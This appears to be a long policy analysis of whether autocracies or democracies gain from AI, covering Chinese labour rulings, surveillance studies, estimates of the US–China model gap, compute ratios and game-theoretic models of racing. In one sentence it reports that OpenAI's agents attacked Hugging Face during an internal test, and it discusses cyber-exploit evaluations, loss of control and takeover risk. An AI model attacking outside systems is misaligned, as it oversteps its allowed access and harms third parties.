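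The AI Plus plan reflects this worry. The State Council wants AI used first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and it tells officials to assess risks to employment and steer investment towards fields that create many jobs. The plan does not forbid companies from replacing workers or set a limit on job losses.

Courts and arbitrators have set firmer limits. Under Chinese labour law, an employer may dismiss a worker if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. Companies have tried to use this clause after automating a job. Beijing's labour authorities published one such case in December 2025, in which a company had dismissed a man who collected map data by hand. The arbitrators ruled that the dismissal was unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice and did not count as such a change.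 A court in Hangzhou ruled similarly in 2026 for a quality-assurance worker who had refused a lower-paid post after the company automated some of his work with AI.

An employer that loses such a case usually owes twice the normal severance pay. This makes replacing staff more expensive, but a company can still hire fewer people or leave posts empty when workers retire. Chinese courts do not have to follow each other's rulings, although the authorities publish cases like these as guidance. The rulings may simply reflect how judges read a 2008 law, since there is no public evidence that party leaders told them to slow automation.

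American companies can replace staff with software faster than Chinese ones can. In nearly every US state, an employer can dismiss someone because software now does the job, without proving that circumstances changed. Many European democracies protect workers much more strongly. So how quickly a company can replace its staff depends heavily on labour law, which isn't consistently stricter in democracies than in autocracies. Frey's claim that China is slowing its own rollout of AI is plausible for jobs like these, though two published disputes are too few to show how much it has slowed across the economy.

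### Surveillance

Autocracies have a more obvious reason to move quickly with technology that helps them watch their citizens. The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy*, the study of Chinese police purchases. Beraja and colleagues compared 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these contracts, 28,023 were between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

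Their basic model asks whether a prefecture, an administrative area below a province, buys more of this technology in the quarter after unrest:

AI(i, t+1) = β × Unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + δ(t) × X(i) + error

Here i is the prefecture and t is the quarter. The term α(t) removes changes that affect all of China at once, γ(i) removes lasting differences between places, and X(i) stands for local conditions such as income and population. The result of interest, β, was about 0.20, meaning that when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its typical variation), purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations.

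This could still mislead if something else caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore used weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but should not otherwise affect police contracts. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38. The result depends partly on how their software randomly divided the data, and the median estimate across 100 such divisions was 0.24. The direction of the effect is convincing, but 0.24 is probably a better guide to its size.

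They then tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to less unrest in places whose police had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so it is less likely that these places had less unrest just because they were richer or more modern.

The companies benefited too. Two years after a firm's first police contract in an area with above-average unrest, it had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, including some for commercial customers. These firms also became three times as likely to start exporting, although exports were rare, with 176 deals among 7,837 companies.

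Beraja and colleagues show that repression and innovation can support each other in one field. Their study doesn't compare China with a democracy, so it can't show that autocracies innovate faster. They don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression. They mention DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as a case of a democracy promoting innovation through its own security needs.

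Beraja, Kao and colleagues also studied exports in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, using 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021. China had 250 and the United States 215. In a 2023 version, they reported that 44% of China's deals were with autocracies and weak democracies, compared with 24% of America's. They classified countries by their Polity scores, which rate political institutions on a scale from autocratic to democratic.

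When unrest rose by one standard deviation, these governments were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy from China that year. The estimates only just reach or narrowly miss statistical significance. The researchers found no such increase in purchases by mature democracies or in purchases from the United States.

Elections also became less free in countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that the technology caused this, because a government that is becoming more repressive may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. They found a similar but less certain decline among autocracies and weak democracies that bought from the United States. Of the 21 countries that imported the most from China during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported less. With so few countries, that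 difference could easily be due to chance.

Ünver and Ertan (2024), in *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade*, are more sceptical. They compared importers of American and Chinese technology from 2010 to 2020 and found that Chinese exports were not associated with democratic decline. The decline that others blame on Chinese AI also appeared among countries that bought American AI. For most indicators, imports from either country had no significant effect on how capable a state was or how fast its technology advanced. As in the export study, cause and effect are hard to separate because countries chose what to buy. But the results give little reason to think that buying AI quickly turns a weak autocracy into an effective one.

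Democracies also buy these systems. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), written for the Carnegie Endowment, covered 176 countries and found AI surveillance in at least 75. It was in use in 51% of liberal democracies and 37% of closed autocracies, probably in part because democracies tend to be richer. Feldstein recorded whether a country had the technology, but not how much it had or whether courts limited its use, so a country that scans faces at one airport counts the same as one that tracks an ethnic minority.

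His index also covered only one point in time and was compiled by one full-time researcher and some volunteers. When Beraja and colleagues checked its 1,300 sources, they could confirm an AI trade deal in only 313, although some of the rest may have described systems that countries built themselves. The index can't establish that democracies use surveillance more than autocracies do, but it does make it hard to argue that democratic consent keeps the technology out.

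### Does surveillance produce useful data?

Authoritarian states collect a great deal of data that companies can use to train AI, and Zhang argues that this gives China and the UAE a "massive advantage". Chinese firms with government contracts get access to public and private data, and UAE firms have trained models on anonymised hospital records. Western companies that want similar data face privacy laws and copyright lawsuits. China and the UAE have such laws too, Zhang writes, but enforce them loosely when they get in the way of AI.

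She relies partly on research by David Yang, an economist who co-wrote *AI-tocracy*. His argument in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) is specifically about facial recognition. Police cameras supply huge numbers of faces, and a company can use what its software learns from them in commercial products. This is a real advantage, but it does not obviously carry over to language models, because street video won't teach a model to write software or prove a theorem.

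Qian makes a broader version of this objection. American and Chinese companies draw mostly on the same internet for pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, which uses a large body of text. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Much of what Chinese people write is inside apps such as WeChat, which block outside companies from collecting it, and Chinese firms have little reason to share data with competitors.

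Developers then improve the model through post-training, for example by having it practise tasks and rewarding good results. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026. This stage needs specialised examples and well-designed tasks, which surveillance does not produce. Chinese laboratories still buy some of this data, and Qian thinks China's own industry for producing it is at a very early stage.

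Her argument is convincing for today's frontier models. It is weaker for medicine or robotics, where hospital records and factory data could matter a lot and a government might force their owners to share them. Even so, people have questioned China's supposed lead in data for years. The Star's *Think China’s data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* (2019) described a report that compared China and the United States on five features of useful data and found China ahead on some but behind on others.

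In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts describe a different kind of advantage, which comes from data flowing between democracies and autocracies. Autocracies can use free discussion from democracies to improve their tools of repression, while companies in democracies train AI models on text that censors and propagandists have shaped. According to Journal of Democracy's *Safeguarding Democracy for the AI Era*, Yang and Roberts think autocracies have the advantage.

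The first half of that exchange works less well than it sounds, because Chinese censors need examples of dissent to train their software, and the more dissent they suppress, the fewer examples they have. They can fill some of the gap with posts from X or Facebook, which makes them depend on free speech abroad. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that people on Chinese platforms use coded language that rarely appears on Western ones, so the imported posts are only partly useful.

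### What holds autocracies back

Censorship slows Chinese developers, who have to filter training data, write test questions and retrain models that give forbidden answers. Nobody has published a good estimate of the delay. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have built strong models under these rules, so the delay is clearly manageable. It may grow as AI agents begin to act for their users, because officials then have to worry about a system's actions as well as its answers.

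Rulers also want to keep control over the people who build the technology. Beijing stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, in November 2020, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised regulators. It then cracked down on other technology companies. Entrepreneurs who saw this may avoid ideas that could annoy the party, or move abroad. Beraja and colleagues list this risk of expropriation among the things that usually discourage innovation in autocracies, though they think state demand outweighed it in facial recognition.

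Surveillance also doesn't let a government ignore what people want. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that recorded protests in China have continued to rise despite the country's cameras and automated censorship. People still object to unpaid wages, land seizures and pollution. In 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns spread across the country and turned into open criticism of the leadership. The rise in protests does not contradict the finding in *AI-tocracy*, because surveillance can prevent some protests while the total still increases. But leaders who expect AI to cause job losses can't assume that it will also stop the unemployed from protesting.

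Carrozza and colleagues add that China spent decades building its system of control on top of neighbourhood committees, local party officials and local police. AI makes these people more effective without replacing them, so Beijing still depends on what they do and report.

Local officials have strong reasons to report good news, since their promotion depends on it. In *Juking the Stats*, the political scientist Jeremy Wallace explains that leaders in Beijing use economic statistics as an easy way to judge lower officials, which gives those officials a motive to alter the numbers. Wallace compared provinces' reported economic growth with their electricity use, which is harder to fake. The gap widened in years when provincial leaders changed, when good figures matter most for careers.

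China's rush to build data centres suggests that AI has the same problem. After ChatGPT's release, local governments and companies across the country announced hundreds of data centres. By early 2025 up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle, according to Chinese press reports cited by MIT Technology Review. Some investors had built in the wrong places or with the wrong chips, and some had cared more about subsidies than customers. Elected governments also waste money on fashionable technology, but their auditors, journalists and opposition parties are freer to expose the waste.

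The AI Plus targets give every province another number to report. A local official who has to show 70% penetration by 2027 can either help firms redesign their work around AI, which is slow and may fail, or count new phones toward the target.

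## How far ahead are the democracies, and how much could they slow down?

Recent estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Passing a law can take longer than that, so if losing the lead does lasting harm (premise 4), democracies have very little time to deliberate. But Chinese companies advance quickly partly because they follow American ones closely. If slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, democracies can take more time than the lead alone suggests.

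### Measuring a lead in months

The most widely used figure for the gap between American and Chinese models comes from Epoch AI, a research institute, which puts the average at seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025. Epoch combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and works out how long ago the best American model was no better, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The largest gap was 14 months, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model passed it in May 2024. The smallest was four months.

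These figures look more exact than they are. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models of 2025, scored 145.3, with a confidence interval from 139.8 to 153.2. That range includes the scores of OpenAI's o3, which was five months older, and GPT-5, which was then among the best models in the world. So Qwen3-Max may have been five months behind or roughly level.

A lead of the same number of months can also represent more or less progress. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That gap equaled eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

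### Why the estimates differ

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so comparing open with closed models is almost the same as comparing China with the United States. Epoch's four-month and seven-month figures differ partly because the four-month figure covers only 2026, while the seven-month figure averages over several years, including the long period before a Chinese model matched GPT-4.

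Epoch's use of release dates is a bigger problem. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. For this reason, a December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis adds about two months to the American lead, though this is a rough personal estimate.

According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview before the end of the year. Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview in April, so if he was right, China was up to about eight months behind.

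Results also depend on what the test measures. The Arena leaderboard ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, a gap that Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, puts at 2.7%. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. By the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point lead means people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

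In July 2026 Kimi K3, made by the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding ranking, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Days later the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a weaker result for K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models took full control of the target, the most severe level, in 20 cases, while K3 never did.

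The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to find out what the models could do. K3's safeguards blocked none of the attacks. An attacker might therefore get more help from the weaker Chinese model than from the public version of a stronger American one.

The two institutes disagree about the trend. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier and said the gap was widening. The British institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index showed a steady gap, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda.

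By late November 2026 the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, another combined score, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model had 47, although a recent change in the index's method accounts for some of the difference. Six to nine months is a reasonable range for the present lead, and the upper end is more likely if internal models are counted.

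### Whose lead it is

A few American companies hold this lead, and voters in other democracies have no direct say over how they use it. Epoch AI has found no frontier model from outside the United States since 2023. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*.

No single company stays ahead for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model has kept it for about seven weeks. So a company that slows down alone may lose its place to an American competitor long before a Chinese one catches up. A government that wants to use some of the national lead for deliberation would have to slow all the leading companies together.

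### Can democracies slow only as much as they lead?

Amodei thinks American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese ones. If they slow by more, he writes in a passage that Qian quotes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). This claim depends on the assumption, implied by "unpaced", that Chinese companies would keep their present speed whatever American ones did.

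A simple formula shows how much depends on this:

lead after = lead before − months × (follower's speed − leader's speed)

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and its companies spend a year at half speed, making six months' worth of normal progress. If China keeps its normal pace, it makes twelve months of progress and the American lead falls to three months. If China slows by a quarter because it has less to copy, it makes nine months of progress and the lead falls to six.

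| China's speed during the year | American lead afterwards, in months of normal progress | How long ago the best American model was only as good as China's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 months |
| 0.75 | 6 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 9 | 15 months |

At China's normal pace the lead would disappear after 18 months, and at three-quarters of that pace after three years. The last column shows what Epoch's method would report. In the middle row, the reported lead would rise from nine months to twelve while the actual difference in capability shrank by a third, because a slow leader takes longer to make the same progress. A government that slowed its companies would therefore need to compare capabilities directly, since the usual measure could hide that its lead was shrinking.

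The drop of a quarter is an assumption. It would follow if half of China's progress depended on new American models and that half slowed by the same proportion as American progress. Nobody has directly measured how much of China's progress depends on those models.

### How much China gains by following

ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and faces less wind. Distillation is the best-known way to follow closely, but a company can also adopt methods that the leader has already shown to work, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. It can steal the leader's secrets or hear about them from researchers.

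The main estimate of how much China gains by following American labs comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and is explained by ChinaTalk. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch observes. ChinaTalk suspects that other kinds of following reduce it a little more, and concludes that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow at all.

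Distillation works in some settings. After DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Saif Khan, a Washington researcher quoted in the article, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan has worked with IFP, co-writing *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* with Fist and colleagues, so his estimate may not be independent support for IFP's figure.

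People who train models are less sure. Beren (2026) writes in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come later, when the model practises tasks whose results a computer can check. He thinks Chinese labs copy because it is cheap, and that they could pay Chinese experts for similar data if they had to. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looks at what three Chinese companies used Claude for and calls the impact "very mixed".

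Some ideas also spread without anyone copying a model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Once one lab shows that something is possible, others try to do it too. Better protection against distillation would not stop this, but slower research would reduce it, because other labs would have fewer breakthroughs to imitate.

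Following may also make it harder to take the lead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to Chinese media, he thought copying Claude could close the gap but would make it hard to surpass Claude. The Hindustan Times article compares a follower to a water-skier, who can't overtake the boat. A cyclist who has saved energy behind the leader can overtake, so choosing either comparison presupposes an answer to whether followers can take the lead. Zhang's decision suggests that at least one large Chinese company wants to be able to do so.

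### What the compute ratios count

IFP's 16-to-1 ratio is the highest of several. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, gives a ratio of 9 to 1 because it compares the two countries' total AI compute. Epoch estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, or roughly 7 to 1. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a ratio of 5 to 1.

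If a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, each doubling gives about 3.25 months. The last column of the table uses that rate to convert the other ratios into leads, a calculation their sources do not make.

| Source | What it compares | Ratio | Lead the ratio implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | Top American labs with Chinese labs | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| Parrack | All AI compute in each country | 9 to 1 | 10 months |
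| Epoch AI | AI compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 | 7 to 1 | 9 months |
| AI Futures Project | American with Chinese compute | 5 to 1 | 7.5 months |
| Parrack | One leading American lab with a Chinese counterpart | 3.5 to 1 | 6 months |

The last row is a problem for IFP's argument. A company trains a model with its own chips, so comparing single companies may be the right way to predict which country has the best model. That comparison gives a lead of about six months, which is close to what Epoch observes and leaves almost no difference for distillation to explain. AI Futures Project likewise attributes a lead of only three to six months to both countries dividing their chips among many companies. The 13-to-14-month figure could therefore be much too high, and China might not slow much if America did.

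The doubling rule also implies that the American labs would lose only about three months of their lead if they gave up half their compute, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. ChinaTalk relies on this when it concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

Parrack cares more about the national total. He estimates that a 3.5-to-1 advantage in compute makes research only about 1.9 times faster, because extra chips allow more experiments but many experiments have to wait for earlier results. On this estimate, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. A lab would then have to give up about three-quarters of its research compute to work at half speed, so the year in the example above would be a severe restriction.

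He would let the United States cap research compute at, say, twice China's level, which should still extend the American lead, and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. He calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China to run AI in the economy and the armed forces. This counts the matching amount only once; if four American labs each used that much, the advantage would still be 14 to 1.

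Parrack also argues that pacing may lose less time than it seems to, because accidents cause delays too. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

### Slower development and delayed release

A government can slow companies' research, or it can let research continue and make companies wait longer before releasing new models. ChinaTalk treats these as separate policies with different effects on the lead.

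ChinaTalk expects delayed release to preserve the true gap between American and Chinese models, and possibly to widen it. Suppose learning from released American models saves Chinese labs six months, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months. Chinese labs would then have only older models to learn from and would lose about six months, while American research continued at full speed. The gap between released models would look smaller at first, because Chinese labs would keep releasing models while American companies kept their better ones in-house.

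Delaying a model's release gives legislators more time before citizens have to live with it, but the company already has the model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which a later release date would not have prevented. A delay also doesn't stop spies or departing employees from passing on what a lab has learned. Slowing research addresses both problems but gives up more of the lead.

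Delay also costs American companies money. According to ChinaTalk, their lost sales would not necessarily go to Chinese companies, but some probably would. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model in five of CAISI's seven tests, and the American company Cursor had already built its own coding model on a Chinese one.

Many proposed rules would hardly slow AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists requirements such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model can attack critical infrastructure, and calls them "relatively cheap asks". A legislature can debate measures like these without setting development back by months.

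### Where the case for slowing could fail

China could pool its chips in one national project. Going by Parrack's company ratio, a project that used all of China's AI compute would have more than any single American lab if China's leading lab has less than about 29% of the country's total. The Hindustan Times article reports that each of America's technology giants has more compute than all its Chinese competitors combined, but those giants also use their chips to serve customers. To pool compute, Beijing would have to take chips away from paying customers and get rival companies to cooperate. The possibility of pooling is still the strongest objection to a slowdown based on the national ratio, unless the American government could pool compute too.

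The compute advantage also depends on keeping foreign chips out of China. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. By the doubling rule above, doubling China's chips would cut the American lead by about three months. China's own factories are less of a threat in the short run. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips.

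Recursive self-improvement could make a small lead grow. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a METR report, which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. If American companies worked at double speed for a year while Chinese ones kept their normal pace, a nine-month lead would become 21 months. Slowing down would give up that gain. It would be more dangerous if the United States used up its lead and China automated its research first, because a small Chinese lead could then grow in the same way.

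Naam thinks such forecasts claim more than the evidence supports. In OpenAI's own research, the length of tasks that its agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. Automated researchers also need chips to run on, which gives the country with more chips an advantage. The uncertainty is still a strong reason not to use up the whole lead, because misjudging it by a few months would do much more harm if progress were speeding up.

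A lead in models may also give a country little power. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) puts the United States ahead in software and agents, and China ahead in physical AI. Bauschard would worry about a lead that let one country break into weapons systems the other could not defend. He points out that even AI-driven drones need minerals, factories and supply chains.

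If a few months' lead in models brings little power, democracies lose little by slowing down and gain little security by racing ahead. Compute may be a better guide to power than model scores, since it determines how many copies of a model a country can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls affect a whole industry more than a single training run. China can therefore have one excellent model and still lack the chips to use it widely.

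### How large a lead would be enough?

Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough. She inferred from the policies people supported that they wanted it to be as large as possible. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the lead at "six to nine months" and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The same reasoning would apply equally to a lead of two years.

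Fist and colleagues propose a different trigger. They want to extend the lead to gain time to manage risks, but would slow companies down only when automated AI research passed a defined threshold of danger. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. Unlike "further ahead", their threshold is at least something a legislature could decide in advance.

Qian thinks people keep asking for a larger lead partly because they expect China to speed up suddenly, thanks to its many engineers or its cheap electricity. Prominent Chinese researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Chinese labs pay researchers about an eighth as much as American labs do and give them fewer chips for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

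Less reassuringly, 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of China's top AI graduates stay there to work. But new graduates take years to change the balance between two countries, and Qian claims only that talent would not matter much during a limited slowdown. If the United States made it harder for foreign researchers to stay, it could also lose some of its advantage, because people of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of its top AI researchers in 2025.

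Qian's reply about electricity also applies to a slowdown, because a year of slower American research would not give China the advanced chips it lacks. She worries that unless people confront these fears directly, "get ahead first" will remain an argument against regulation no matter how far ahead the United States is.

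## When does fear of a rival make it rational to race?

Many people who want the United States to race accept that AI could be dangerous. They argue that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so a government that slowed down would only give up the lead. Others think that each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which conclusion follows from which assumptions, but not which assumptions are true.

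### Two games

Suppose that two countries each decide whether to slow AI development or race. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is how good the result is for Country 1, and the second is how good it is for Country 2. All the numbers are invented. This table is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950:

| | Country 2 slows | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
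| Country 1 slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Country 1 races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Country 2 slows, Country 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Country 1 therefore does better by racing, whatever Country 2 does. Country 2 is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

A stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone:

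| | Country 2 slows | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Country 1 races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Country 1 now does better by slowing if Country 2 slows, and by racing if Country 2 races. Slowing together and racing together are both stable, because neither country gains by switching alone. Two countries that would both rather slow can therefore end up racing out of mistrust.

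The two games call for different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country gains by breaking an agreement even when it is certain the other will keep it, so the agreement needs penalties large enough to outweigh that gain. In a stag hunt, neither country wants to cheat if the other complies, so each needs evidence that the other will comply. The evidence doesn't have to be perfect. With the numbers above, Country 1 should slow down if it thinks Country 2 is more likely than not to do the same.

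### What turns one game into the other

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equal countries trying to build AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. The country that builds it first gets a payoff A, and the other gets a smaller payoff B. If both are equally careful, each has a 50% chance of being first. If one accelerates, the careful one's chance falls to x, and both countries face the extra danger.

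When the other country is careful, accelerating therefore brings this gain:

gain from racing = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the shared harm, and a stag hunt if it is smaller. With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x, the gain is 16. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if they think the harm from the danger is less than 16, and a stag hunt if they think it is more.

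A mutual race stays stable in both cases, however large the danger. Once one country accelerates, both face the full danger anyway, so the other loses nothing more by accelerating too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that players race however large the disaster could be, because coming second is so bad for them. But the RAND model makes the questionable assumption that both countries face the full danger even if the careful one gets there first. If a careful winner would build a safer system, staying careful against a racing rival has some value, and a large enough danger could justify it.

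Countries also make this choice many times, which can help or hurt. In the repeated version of the model, both countries can stay careful even in a prisoner's dilemma if being careful pays better in the meantime:

(chance AGI arrives this round ÷ chance it doesn't) × (gain from racing − shared cost) < extra interim return from being careful

With a gain of 16 and a cost of 10, being careful has to earn a country only 0.67 more per round than racing if the chance of AGI arriving is 10%, but 6 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint is therefore easier to agree on while AGI seems far away. But the careful country probably doesn't earn more in the meantime, because a company that develops models faster usually has better products to sell. A threat to race forever after any breach could also keep both countries careful, if AGI is probably still some way off and both earn more when they are careful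 than when they race.

According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, the race is a stag hunt when the chance that the winner loses control of its AI is above W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad losing control is. For someone who thinks losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of AI takeover at 10% or more.

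That formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, so fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It does affect how much each side needs to trust the other to hold back. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20% and losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing the race is five times as bad as winning is good, the country has to be about 71% sure.

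### A break-even case

A government can also compare the risk that slowing removes with the risk that it adds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that slowing cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 6% but adds a 15% chance that a rival overtakes. Call the harm of the catastrophe C and the harm of being overtaken D. Slowing is better if:

0.04 × C > 0.15 × D

This holds when being overtaken is less than about 27% as bad as the catastrophe. If the rival also slows and the added chance of being overtaken falls to 3%, slowing is better even when being overtaken is up to 1.33 times as bad. The rival's response matters a great deal, but so does whether the extra time makes AI much safer:

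| Slowing cuts the risk of catastrophe to | Rival keeps racing | Rival also slows |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | D below 27% of C | D below 133% of C |
| 9% | D below 7% of C | D below 33% of C |

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of a government that would build superintelligent AI. The government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of the AI if it builds one, and a 20% chance of being dominated by a China that builds one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so holding back looks riskier. If it thought Chinese domination was half as bad as losing control, the two risks would balance.

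People judge these harms very differently. Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen facing Marines implies that being overtaken would be close to the worst outcome. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. If a few months' lead in models brings little power, as some analysts think, D is small and slowing looks much better. The calculation also leaves out the benefits people lose when useful AI arrives later.

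### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work builds on. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score for capability minus safety builds AI first, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. "Enmity" runs from 0, when teams don't mind who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

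If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to μ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore reduces safety. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
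|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

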